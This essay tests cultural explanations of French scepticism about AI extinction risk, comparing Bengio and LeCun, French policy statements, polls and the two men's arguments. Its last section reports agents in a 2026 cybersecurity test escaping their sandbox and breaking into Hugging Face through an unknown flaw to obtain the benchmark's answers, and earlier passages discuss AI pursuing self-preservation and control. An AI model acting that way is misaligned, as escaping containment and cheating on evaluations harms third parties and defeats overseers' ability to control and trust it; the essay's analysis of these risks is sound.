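# Bengio, LeCun and Québec: testing cultural explanations of French scepticism about AI risk

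## What is French scepticism about AI risk, and how is culture said to explain it?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. The worry is that such a system could pursue goals its makers did not intend and get around their restraints, and that people might not get a second attempt. In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement about this risk. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, a commentary dismissive of such fears, the statement began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

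Present harms from AI differ from existential risk. A biased hiring program or a scam that uses a cloned voice to take a pensioner's savings hurts identifiable people today, and a court or a regulator can put some of the harm right. Existential risk concerns an event that has not happened and that nobody could repair afterwards. Politicians sometimes blur the two on purpose. In London in November 2023, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked whether it is not "existential for him" when an old man loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. That is a fair point about priorities, but it uses "existential" in a different sense.

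Scepticism about existential risk from AI is the view that the risk is negligible, or too speculative to guide policy. A sceptic in this sense may still worry a great deal about bias, jobs or elections. Concern is the view that existential risk is likely enough to call for action now.

### What French officials and founders have said

Scepticism of this kind is easy to find near the top of French AI policy. In *AI*, its March 2024 report to the government, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission asked whether people should be afraid of AI and answered, "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant". It recalled that people once expected the speed of trains to blind the passengers. No AI could yet surpass humans at every task, it wrote, let alone threaten humanity. Such prospects were "still hypothetical and may never materialize" and could not be the "alpha and omega" of French policy.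 The Commission still called for vigilance about them and wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems. Its scepticism is therefore the "too speculative to guide policy" kind, not outright denial.

The commissioners were a little careless in describing the warning they set aside. They say that 60 experts and celebrities called preventing extinction a global priority in spring 2023, but in their footnote they cite a March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause large AI experiments. The extinction statement came two months later, and hundreds of people signed it.

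*Introduction to French AI Policy*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong by someone then working with the French government on AI governance, lists two "notable" sceptics among the commission's members, Yann LeCun and Arthur Mensch. Its author complains that the commission treated the abilities of current AI as fixed. This is only partly fair, because a later chapter of the commission's report expects machines to overtake humans in more and more areas, gradually and on an uncertain timetable. But the harms in the report's pessimistic scenario are all social and economic: information bubbles, displaced workers, and a few companies holding the best systems. The scenario does not include an AI escaping human control.

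The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 reflected this outlook. Britain had called the first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. France called its own the AI Action Summit and made safety one of five themes, alongside others such as culture and the future of work. The agenda did not mention the possibility of AI escaping human control. "There's no evidence of that risk today," said Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the summit and a co-chair of the commission. According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction" and the organisers sidelined the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, of Montréal, led that report, which surveyed the evidence on AI's dangers.

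A year later Mensch, who co-founded and runs Mistral, France's best-known AI company, was blunter. At the AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, interviewers asked him about the warnings of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. "These are mostly distraction tactics," he replied. He called the extreme risks "still science fiction". He said the real danger was massive influence over how people think and vote, and that the people who talked about extreme risks owned the tools for exerting it. Mensch competes with both companies, so he could be accused of self-interest too.

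All of these statements come from an elite, and the French public may not share their views. The commission itself reported a 2023 Ipsos poll in which 68% of the French wanted a pause in AI development, compared with 74% of Americans and 79% of Chinese respondents. In spring 2026, OpinionWay polled the French for CeSIA, the French centre for AI safety. According to CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* ("Only 8% of the French want to accelerate AI"), 75% feared losing control of some AI systems and 42% wanted a strong slowdown or a temporary pause. CeSIA campaigns on the issue, and losing control of "some systems" can mean something much milder than losing control of the future. Even if we discount the results heavily for these reasons, the French public is not broadly sceptical about AI risk. Anyone who attributes French scepticism to national culture has to explain why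 that culture influences envoys and founders but seems not to affect most other people.

### The cultural explanation

A cultural explanation is the claim that beliefs, schooling or habits of thought common in a country make its people more sceptical or more concerned. For France, it usually appears as an aside, and people mean different things by it. Castagnet and Santucci's essay *AI Safety and Regulation* comes closest to stating it outright. Geneviève Castagnet heads AI ethics at the French national railway. The essay's subtitle, "If Only Cultural Differences Were Acknowledged Rationally?", is a claim about disputes over AI safety in general, and falls far short of a theory of why French people are unconcerned about extinction from AI.

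Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, gives a more specific explanation based on political culture. He places Macron in the Gaullist tradition, named after Charles de Gaulle, in which France and Europe stand apart from the great powers. To someone in that tradition, an American and British campaign about dangerous AI looks like another way to keep others out of the market. A commenter on the LessWrong post attributed the shifting positions of Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon turned AI pundit, to a French tradition of polemic in which flair matters more than consistency.

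Three ingredients usually go into the story:

- Rationalist schooling: France picks much of its elite through competitive examinations heavy in mathematics, and the graduates supposedly want a proof where Californians will settle for a scenario.
- Secularism: people who like religion kept out of public life hear prophecy in any talk of a coming superior intelligence.
- Distrust of Silicon Valley ideas: on this view extinction talk is marketing, or a bid for power, and the sensible response is to ask who profits.

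Schooling is the part of the cultural explanation with the least evidence. Bouverot earned a doctorate in AI at the École normale supérieure, one of the most selective schools in France, and Mensch studied there too. Both examples fit the explanation, but two alumni of one school are too few to support it.

A sceptic's own words support the secularism explanation, at least. Mensch told the *New York Times* in 2024 that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God", and that he was a strong atheist and so did not believe in AGI (Hogg, 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches or beats people at most tasks. LeCun has also used religious imagery. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that, at the Paris technology fair VivaTech, he likened the safety lobby to the Catholic Church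 resisting the printing press.

Mensch's argument is not sound, because whether a machine can outdo people at most tasks is a question about machines, and an atheist can answer it either way. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, Mensch's former employer, thought AGI was only a few years off. Hogg also points out that Mensch wanted light regulation in Europe, which would give him a reason to play down the dangers whatever he thought about God. The comparison with religion is not especially French either. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* recounts that English-language commentators describe the whole AI dispute as a religious schism, and that opponents of climate scientists similarly call them fanatics.

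Distrust of Silicon Valley is the best documented of the three. In October 2024 the journalist Thibault Prévost published a book on it, *Les prophètes de l'IA*, with a subtitle about why Silicon Valley is selling the apocalypse. Lux Éditeur's *Foreign Rights* catalogue presents the question as "extreme marketing" or real threat, and makes it clear that Prévost leans towards marketing. The French commission had similar suspicions about governments. According to Pouget, it saw an American rule requiring cloud providers to report foreign training of powerful models as an attempt to slow down foreign AI and reinforce American domination. But a country might say the same to protect its own AI companies, whatever its culture, and Pouget himself warns that others will suspect France of doing that.

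National character can just as easily predict the opposite result. The commission blamed the weakness of French innovation partly on "our collective aversion to risk", but a risk-averse people should be more alarmed by talk of extinction than its neighbours. Similarly, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares German and Chinese attitudes, suggests that Western individualism and techno-scepticism may make Germans more cautious about AI. If French culture can account for both indifference and alarm, it explains neither until someone specifies beforehand which people it should affect and how.

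### Four versions of the claim

"French culture" could influence a person through birth, school, language or present surroundings. In France these nearly always occur together, so nobody there needs to tell them apart. The German-Chinese comparison includes a similar caveat that country of residence may be a proxy for culture or only for economic conditions.

One version of the cultural explanation is based on birth: people born in France lean towards scepticism wherever they later live. This is the crudest version and the easiest to check. It is also hard to believe, because the influence would have to come through family and early childhood, and few families discuss superintelligence with young children.

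The schooling explanation is that people educated in France lean towards scepticism because the lycée and the selective schools taught them what a respectable argument looks like. If this is right, French schooling would have little effect on someone who left France as a young child, but some effect on a foreigner who studied in Paris.

The language explanation holds that French speakers in any country lean towards scepticism because they share books, broadcasters and public intellectuals. Prévost, for example, writes for French media but published his attack on the prophets of AI with a Montréal house. If this explanation is right, Québec should be much like France in its views on AI risk.

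On the *residence* explanation, people who live and work in France now lean towards scepticism because of the people around them. Someone who moves from London to Paris should then grow more sceptical over the years, and a French engineer in San Francisco should grow less sceptical.

The residence version is hard to test because it overlaps with an institutional explanation, in which employers, funders, state policy and professional networks make people sceptical or concerned. France has plenty of possible examples of such influence. The commission asked for €5 billion of public money a year for five years to build up French AI, and a government about to spend that much has little incentive to take seriously the idea that AI might end civilisation. Someone who lives in Paris hears Parisian views on AI and may well also earn a salary from a Parisian AI company. This is confounding, because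 the two possible causes occur together and the case cannot show which one shaped the person's view.

*Introduction to French AI Policy* gives an institutional explanation that blames no one. Other countries have influential sceptics too, but it argues that France in mid-2024 lacked prominent people raising the alarm. The whole French AI safety community was about twenty people. It suggests that the government was not closed to the arguments, but that "barely anybody" had tried making them. Someone who favours a cultural explanation can reply that the shortage of alarmed French people itself needs explaining. Still, the institutional explanation makes the testable prediction that a French-speaking society's institutions should begin to shift once it has one eminent scientist who is worried about AI risk.

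An individual explanation attributes a person's view of AI risk to their own reading of the evidence, temperament or experience. Survey research gives this kind of explanation some support. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reviews earlier findings, including a study by Wang that used a standard set of measures of national culture and found that individual differences shaped views of AI more than cultural context did. It also describes a comparison of Chinese and German participants that linked fear of AI to neuroticism in both groups, though acceptance of AI still varied with culture. These studies measured the public's attitudes to AI in general, and it is unknown how far their findings apply to a few dozen officials and scientists with views on extinction.

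### The apparent counterexamples

The cultural explanation of French scepticism about AI risk seems to have some famous counterexamples. Bengio and LeCun were both born in France and are among the founders of modern AI. LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, is perhaps the field's best-known sceptic about AI risk, but Bengio is among the best-known researchers who worry about it. He founded Mila, the Québec AI institute in Montréal, and in June 2025 launched LawZero, a non-profit AI safety laboratory in the same city. So Québec, a mostly French-speaking province, is a centre of the concern that French culture supposedly discourages.

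The four versions do not make the same forecast for these cases, and often they make none.

| Version | Bengio | LeCun | Québec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth in France | sceptical | sceptical | no forecast |
| Schooling in France | weakly sceptical at most, as his family moved to Montréal when he was twelve, before the lycée | sceptical | no forecast |
| French language | sceptical | sceptical | leans sceptical |
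| Living in France now | no forecast | none for his years in America | no forecast |

LeCun therefore serves as a comparison, not as a counterexample to any explanation in the table. He and Bengio were both born in France and share a profession, but they reached opposite views on AI risk. Bengio is limited evidence against the versions based on birth and language, because each describes a tendency that allows for exceptions. As a whole society, Québec would be stronger evidence if its researchers shared Bengio's alarm, but many of them do not.

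## Are Bengio and LeCun a fair test?

Bengio and LeCun now disagree almost completely about existential risk. In mid-September 2026 Bengio told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI and needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (BNN Bloomberg, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). Two weeks later LeCun dismissed the worry entirely (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). How much we can learn about French culture from their disagreement depends on how similar their lives were in other respects.

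### The two lives compared

Most of the career dates below come from Bengio's own CV, *Main titles and distinctions*, and from a short university biography, Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*.

| | Yoshua Bengio | Yann LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Born | Paris, March 1964 | Soisy-sous-Montmorency, near Paris, July 1960 |
| Family | Jewish, from Morocco | French, with a Breton surname |
| Age at leaving France | About 12 | About 27 |
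| Schooling | France, then Montréal from 1977; English-language McGill University from 1982 | France throughout; engineering diploma from ESIEE, Paris |
| Doctorate | McGill, 1991 | Université Pierre et Marie Curie, Paris, 1987 |
| Bell Labs, New Jersey | 1992–93 | 1988–96, then AT&T Labs |
| CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | Senior fellow from 2004, programme co-director 2014–2025 | Co-director of the same programme |
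| 2018 Turing Award | Shared with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton | Shared with Bengio and Hinton |
| Main employers since | Université de Montréal (from 1993), Mila, LawZero | New York University (from 2003), Meta (2013–2025), AMI Labs |
| Lives in | Canada | United States |

Bengio left France too young to attend a lycée, which starts at about fifteen, or to sit the competitive examinations that follow. His family moved to Montréal in 1977, "when Bengio was 12 years old", according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Yoshua Bengio*. His birthday is 5 March, so he was twelve only if they arrived before that date, and otherwise thirteen. According to an admiring profile, SPYSCAPE's *How True Superhero Yoshua Bengio Became The Godfather of AI*, the family spent a year in Casablanca before emigrating, so he may have left France at eleven.

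Bengio and his younger brother bought their first computers in Montréal with money from a newspaper round. He took all three of his degrees at McGill, and he says in McGill Reporter's *Yoshua Bengio co-recipient of A.M. Turing Award* that he "discovered artificial neural networks" while looking for a master's topic there. So he learned computing and AI in Canada, and studied at an English-language university. But since 1993 he has taught at the Université de Montréal, which works in French, so he remains a good test of the language version of the cultural explanation.

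LeCun grew up on the outskirts of Paris, as Carnegie Corporation's *Yann LeCun* (2024) recounts, and stayed in France until he had a doctorate. He then spent a year with Hinton in Toronto and moved to Bell Labs. That was almost four decades ago, and he has now lived in North America longer than in France.

LeCun "remains in New York", where he still teaches, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*, but he has kept strong ties with France. He left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, which Fortune (2025) reported would have its headquarters in Paris. He also belongs to the Académie des sciences and held a visiting chair at the Collège de France in 2016.

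Professionally, the two men are very well matched. Bengio's CV places him in "Larry Jackel and Yann LeCun's group" during his year at Bell Labs. They later ran a CIFAR programme together, according to a Facebook AI biography of LeCun, and the programme funded some of the early breakthroughs in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. (Bengio's CV lists him as a CIFAR fellow from 2004. The Canadian Encyclopedia says he joined in 2019, which is when he took up a CIFAR chair.) They also founded one of the field's main conferences together in 2013. Their disagreement over extinction is therefore unlikely to come from one of them having missed some piece of the science.

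### What one counterexample can do

Serious cultural explanations claim only that AI scientists raised in France tend to be sceptics, not that all of them are. A single concerned scientist would refute the universal claim but can only make the tendency less likely, just as one ninety-year-old smoker does not refute the link between smoking and early death.

To calculate the size of the shift, we divide the probability of the observation if the cultural claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, then multiply the odds of the claim by the result. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an AI scientist has a 0.5 chance of being a sceptic if upbringing makes no difference, and that a French upbringing raises this chance to 0.8 if the cultural claim is true.

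- LeCun is a sceptic. The cultural claim gave that a probability of 0.8 and its denial gave it 0.5, so his case multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6.
- Bengio is concerned. The cultural claim gave that a probability of only 0.2, and its denial 0.5, so his case multiplies the odds by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.
- Together they multiply the odds by 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.

Someone who started out undecided, at 50%, should now put the cultural claim at about 39%.

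All of this assumes that Bengio, who emigrated at about twelve, had a French upbringing. If he did not, the cultural claim does not apply to him, so his concern is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, and his factor is 1. The two men together then give a factor of 1.6, and the undecided person should move up to about 62%. This one judgement about Bengio's upbringing changes the evidence from slightly against the cultural claim to slightly in favour of it.

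Twelve years of childhood in France might have part of the effect of a full upbringing there. On the same numbers, the pair supports neither side if those years raise the chance of scepticism from 0.5 to about 0.69, which is five-eighths of the full effect. If Bengio's childhood in France had a smaller effect than that, the pair on balance supports the cultural claim.

Bengio counts fully as French if the claim is about birth, but hardly at all if it is about schooling. It is important to decide which version to test without looking at his opinions. Had he been a sceptic, someone might well have credited his Parisian childhood, and perhaps his parents, who took part in the revolts of 1968 according to SPYSCAPE. Anyone who would have counted him as French in that case also has to count him as French when he is worried about AI risk.

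Neither 0.64 nor 1.6 is strong evidence anyway. On the statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale for such factors, anything between about a third and three is hardly worth mentioning. Stronger evidence would require many more cases. Ten scientists raised in France, eight of them sceptics, would multiply the odds by 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or about 7. Twenty in the same proportion would multiply them by about 47, which most people should find strong.

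Multiplying the factors like this also requires the cases to be independent, and Bengio and LeCun are not. They are old colleagues who have argued about AI risk in public, and either may have hardened the other's position. LeCun also sat on the French government's AI commission, so he is not independent of French policy. If he helped persuade French officials to doubt existential risk, citing him as one more French sceptic counts the same opinion twice.

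The figure of 0.5 for everyone else may also be too low, because plenty of people with no French upbringing are sceptics. One is Michael I. Jordan, an American pioneer of machine learning who supervised Bengio at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1991–92. He calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026). Mensch had used almost the same words in New Delhi earlier that year. If seven in ten AI scientists everywhere shared this view, LeCun's scepticism would multiply the odds of the cultural claim by only 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14.

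Jordan now works in Paris at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, but in 2019, as a professor at Berkeley, he was already objecting to the way people talked about artificial intelligence. This weakens him as an example for the residence version, although his target then was the term itself and not existential risk. Some sceptics may also move to Paris because they find it congenial, in which case their views would explain why they live there.

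### Too many differences at once

John Stuart Mill described the ideal comparison in *A System of Logic* (1843). In his method of difference, we compare a case where something happens with one where it does not, making sure the two are alike in every respect except one. That difference must be the cause, or at least an indispensable part of it. A gardener uses this method when she gives fertiliser to one of two identical plants in identical pots on the same windowsill.

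Bengio and LeCun were both born in France, work in the same field, and have shared a laboratory, a research programme and a prize. Nothing they have in common can by itself explain why they disagree. The comparison therefore rules out some crude ideas, such as that being born in France, or having helped to invent deep learning, is enough to make somebody a sceptic. It does not show that the shared factors have no influence. Birth in France could have nudged both men towards scepticism, with something stronger pushing Bengio the other way.

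Mill's method requires a single difference, but Bengio and LeCun differ in many ways, any of which could explain their disagreement about AI risk. LeCun was raised in France and Bengio mostly was not. LeCun spent twelve years at Meta, one of the largest companies developing AI, while Bengio stayed at a public university. LeCun lives in New York and Bengio in Montréal. Bengio's parents were immigrants from Morocco who, according to SPYSCAPE, gave up pharmacy and economics for community theatre. The two men may also differ in temperament. SPYSCAPE emphasises Bengio's love of science fiction since childhood, which would fit an individual explanation.

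Upbringing and employer are the most troublesome combination because each is central to a rival explanation. Suppose the institutional claim, with the same illustrative numbers, is that working for a big AI company raises the chance of scepticism from 0.5 to 0.8. LeCun worked for one and is a sceptic, which gives a factor of 1.6. Bengio did not, so the claim does not change the probability of his view and his factor is 1. The total is 1.6, the same as for the cultural claim when Bengio did not count as raised in France. Upbringing and employer are therefore confounded, and the two men's views support both explanations equally. Someone who found culture twice as likely as employers beforehand should still find it twice as likely afterwards.

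If Bengio does count as French, the two claims no longer tie. The cultural claim gets 0.64 and the institutional one 1.6, so the pair favours employers over upbringing as the explanation by a factor of 2.5. That is still below Jeffreys' threshold, and it depends on the same biographical judgement. The contrast in employment is also less sharp than it looks. LeCun has been a professor at New York University since 2003 and kept the post while at Meta. Bengio co-founded a start-up, Element AI, in 2016, and Microsoft and Google DeepMind are among Mila's donors.

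Mill thought his method would fail for questions about nations. He argued that two countries with different trade policies will always differ in many other ways that might affect their wealth. Bengio's and LeCun's careers are so long that they are almost as hard to match.

### Why people cite this pair

Many AI scientists are of French origin, and most of them never come up in arguments about national character. People cite Bengio and LeCun because they are famous and because they disagree. This is a selection effect, and it influences what the example can prove.

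Suppose a writer looks for two eminent AI scientists of French birth who disagree about AI risk. Any pair the writer finds will include one sceptic and one concerned person, whether or not culture has any influence. If both scientists count as raised in France, their disagreement is then no evidence about culture, and the factor of 0.64 becomes 1.

The result is different if only LeCun counts as raised in France, because it is then still informative that he is the sceptic rather than Bengio. On the illustrative numbers, if the cultural claim is true, the probability of a sceptical LeCun and a concerned Bengio is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Given that the two disagree, LeCun should be the sceptic four times in five, compared with one time in two if culture has no influence. The factor is 0.8 / 0.5, which is 1.6 again. Selection therefore removes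 the evidence that Bengio seemed to provide against the cultural explanation, but leaves the weak evidence for it. People who cite the pair as a refutation are relying on the evidence that selection removes.

One defence of the example is that the Turing Award judges chose these two, rather than a writer looking for a disagreement. The judges honoured Bengio, LeCun and Hinton for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in neural networks, according to the citation in Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Yann LeCun*. They announced the prize in March 2019, four years before extinction became a mainstream subject. Selecting the French-born winners from that list gives both men, whatever their opinions, and the original 0.64 stands if Bengio counts as French. This defence is reasonable, but one could start from many other lists, such as members of the Académie des sciences or founders of French AI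 companies, and I suspect the Turing trio is a popular example because its members fell out.

Fame also distorts the comparison. A scientist with a permanent post and a Turing Award can voice an unpopular opinion with little risk. A junior official in a Paris ministry has more to lose by sounding alarmist, and so may be more likely to absorb the views of colleagues and others nearby. Even a perfectly matched pair of Turing Award winners would therefore be a poor guide to how culture affects officials and founders.

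### Evidence that could separate the causes

Comparing one person at different times is more useful than comparing two people, because a person's childhood stays fixed. According to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio decided in 2023 to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic risks from AI after seeing how fast private laboratories were advancing. By then he had been away from France for more than 45 years and at the same university for thirty. Neither his upbringing nor his main employer had changed, so neither can explain the timing of his decision. LeCun's departure from Meta allows a similar comparison, because his employer changed while his childhood, city and professorship stayed the same.

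This method cannot detect an influence that stays constant. For example, French schooling might lead people to demand more evidence before they take a frightening scenario seriously. Someone with that schooling could still change their mind when the evidence became strong enough, but would do so later than a colleague educated elsewhere. A study of that person alone would show the effect of the new evidence but not the effect of the schooling.

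Comparing siblings holds family background steady while careers vary. Bengio could be compared with his younger brother Samy, who also moved to Montréal and now works on AI at Apple. Families who emigrated with children of different ages would be a better test of whether schooling explains the scepticism. An elder sister who finished the lycée in France and a brother who went to secondary school in Québec would share parents and a first language but not the education that supposedly matters.

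The best evidence would probably come from comparing colleagues at one institute. Mila had nearly 200 academic researchers and about 1,200 other researchers and students by 2025, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. Some of them presumably grew up in France and others in Québec. If both groups answered the same question about existential risk, the institute they share could not explain a difference between their answers. Standard formulas suggest that about forty people in each group would be enough to detect a difference between 50% and 80% scepticism four times out of five. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% would take nearly 400 in each group, which may be more French-raised researchers than Mila has.

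Such a survey would have to reach people who do not care about the subject, since those with strong views are more likely to reply. It would also have to account for researchers choosing where they work. Someone who leaves Paris for Bengio's institute may already be more worried than the friends who stayed. AMI Labs could allow the reverse comparison, of one employer across four cities, because Built In reports that it plans offices in New York, Montréal and Singapore as well as Paris. But in any of these cities, people who join a company chaired by LeCun are unlikely to be a random sample of opinion on extinction risk.

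## Do the two men's arguments reflect a national culture?

If French culture made LeCun a sceptic, he might rely on arguments that are common in France and rare elsewhere. Both men have often explained their views at length, so we can check this without deciding how French Bengio's childhood was.

### LeCun's case

LeCun thinks people expect a very intelligent machine to want to take over because people often want to dominate each other, and they project this desire onto the machine. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in a 2019 *Scientific American* essay, "Don't Fear the Terminator". In their view, humans evolved as social animals, so they have drives to survive and to gain rank, but an AI did not evolve and need not have any such drive, however clever it is.

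LeCun also thinks that today's leading systems lack abilities that general intelligence requires. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting text. LeCun says they understand too little about the physical world to foresee the results of an action and plan accordingly. "There is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them, he said at VivaTech in 2026, according to French Tech Journal. In Seoul that October, he said that current AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). Software development is a large exception, because an AI would need software skills to break out of a computer.

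LeCun's doubts about language models cannot fully support his scepticism about AI risk, since he expects other methods to succeed and founded AMI Labs to develop them. He therefore also has to argue that engineers can keep such machines under control. He told an audience in Seoul that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He proposes a design called "objective-driven AI", which *Safety vs Innovation?* (Daou, 2026) describes as building safety into the architecture. Such a system would plan its actions to meet its designers' objectives within limits they had also set.

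In June 2023 LeCun gave another reason for confidence. He said people "are not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems that nobody has thoroughly tested in sandboxes, which are isolated environments for testing software (Fortune (2023)).

LeCun's last argument is that fear of extinction leads to restrictions, which leave AI in the hands of a few companies. At VivaTech he accused Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal, which would stop developers from publishing models that anybody can run and modify. He wants there to be many AI assistants because each one is biased, as each newspaper is. According to The Decoder, he has also said that Amodei may have a "huge superiority complex" about who deserves access to AI. These are reasons to oppose certain policies, but they don't show that AI is safe, because a company could exploit a real danger.

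### Bengio's case

Bengio argues that an AI could seek power without having a human desire for it. He explained how in a September 2026 essay, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, then adjust it by trial and error so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The resulting system behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded. Staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it would help with almost any goal. Researchers call these instrumental goals, and a system that plans well enough may pursue them without anyone asking it to.

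Bengio says that words such as "seek" are shorthand, as in "a plant seeks sunlight", and that his argument does not depend on machines having feelings. He adds that models learn from human writing, which is full of examples of self-preservation. This is a good reply to LeCun, because a machine could acquire through imitation a drive that evolved in humans.

Bengio next claims that nobody can show that powerful systems will stay under control. In his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he considers the objection that a superhuman AI would understand our values, so we could tell it not to harm us. He answers that understanding what people want is different from doing it, just as companies understand the law and still look for loopholes. In his view, more than a decade of research on the problem had produced little reassurance.

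Given that uncertainty, he recommends what he calls "agnostic prudence". The FAQ invites experts to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation does not change much:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic task.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with ours.
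- D: if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. If, to use invented numbers, A, B and C each have a probability of 0.5 and defences work nine times in ten, the risk is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.1, or about 4%. LeCun would object most to the figures for C and D. If defences work 999 times in 1,000, the risk falls to about 0.04%.

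Bengio also asks people to average over the values they are unsure of. Someone might be 90% sure that the optimistic figure for defences is right, but think there is a 10% chance that defences work only half the time. For this person, the average chance that defences fail is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5%, and the overall risk is 1.9%. That is about fifty times the optimist's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. LeCun can therefore call the risk negligible only if he is very sure of his engineering argument. A sceptic can fairly reply that the 10% is a guess, and that such guesses could make almost any imagined disaster look alarming.

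Both men use aviation as an analogy. LeCun argues that engineers learned to make jets safe even though they were dangerous machines. In his speech to the UN Security Council in September 2026, Bengio argued that governments should license advanced AI as they do aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. Airlines cannot carry passengers on a new type of jet until its maker has satisfied a regulator, so the analogy supports Bengio's argument at least as well as LeCun's. Bengio also listed concentration of power as one of three global threats, along with misuse and loss of control. LeCun fears concentration of power too, but he expects restrictions to make it worse.

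### Arguing in public in 2023

On 22 June 2023 the two men met in Toronto for a Munk Debate, part of a Canadian series of public debates, on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, an American computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against. In *Munk AI debate* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who favours Bengio's side but criticises both, summarised what each side believed.

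| | When might AI reach or pass human level? | Will language models lead there? | Is there an existential risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and Tegmark | Possibly in 5–20 years | They are a large part of the reason to expect it | Yes, and people must admit it in order to solve it |
| LeCun | Possibly in 5–20 years | No, but other research could | No, because engineers will solve it |
| Mitchell | Not in the foreseeable future | No, and LeCun's own programme will fail too | No, and talk of it distracts from bias and misinformation |

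LeCun's view on timing was closer to his opponents' than to his partner's. Byrnes compares LeCun's disagreement with Bengio to two views of fire in a city. An outsider notices that fires rarely spread and concludes that they are not a great problem. The fire chief thinks about spreading fires all day, which is partly why they rarely spread. If LeCun expects AI to be safe because people will work hard on safety, he and Bengio disagree more about whether that work is on course to succeed than about the machines.

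Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a forum post. Support then fell by three points, so the organisers declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners (Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate*). The voting system failed at the end and people had to vote by email, so the shift may only reflect who voted. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, which does not follow, because many more could have switched in both directions and cancelled out. The result suggests that about ninety minutes of argument from four eminent scientists had little net effect, although 92% of the audience had said beforehand that they might change their minds.

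In October 2023 LeCun continued the argument on Facebook, urging the "silent majority" of AI scientists who trusted the technology to speak up. VentureBeat described the exchange that followed, which ran to more than 150 comments. Bengio replied that nobody yet knew how to design powerful AI that was safe, and he compared publishing such systems openly to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun rejected the comparison because, he said, people design AI to enhance human intelligence and weapons to do harm. He thought that researchers should design safe systems instead of imagining catastrophes, and that plenty of money was already going into safety.

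Jason Eisner, a professor at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, supported Bengio's analogy. Bengio conceded to him that nobody could reduce the risks to zero, but thought restricting access would limit the harm. This is more moderate than a line in his open letter to AI company staff, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026): "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Taken literally, that line would make the estimates in his FAQ pointless, because any number above zero would be too high.

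### Two readings of the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the benchmark's answers. Marcus explains in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that they found and used a previously unknown security flaw. Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected the break-in.

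LeCun had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. He blamed the companies, whose sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and said that many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity. This is hard to reconcile with his position in 2023, when he gave careful testing in sandboxes as a reason not to worry. He could reply that nobody had given these agents infinite power, and that a leaky sandbox is an ordinary fault that engineers can fix. But his argument depended on developers being careful, and by his own account some of the leading developers were not careful.

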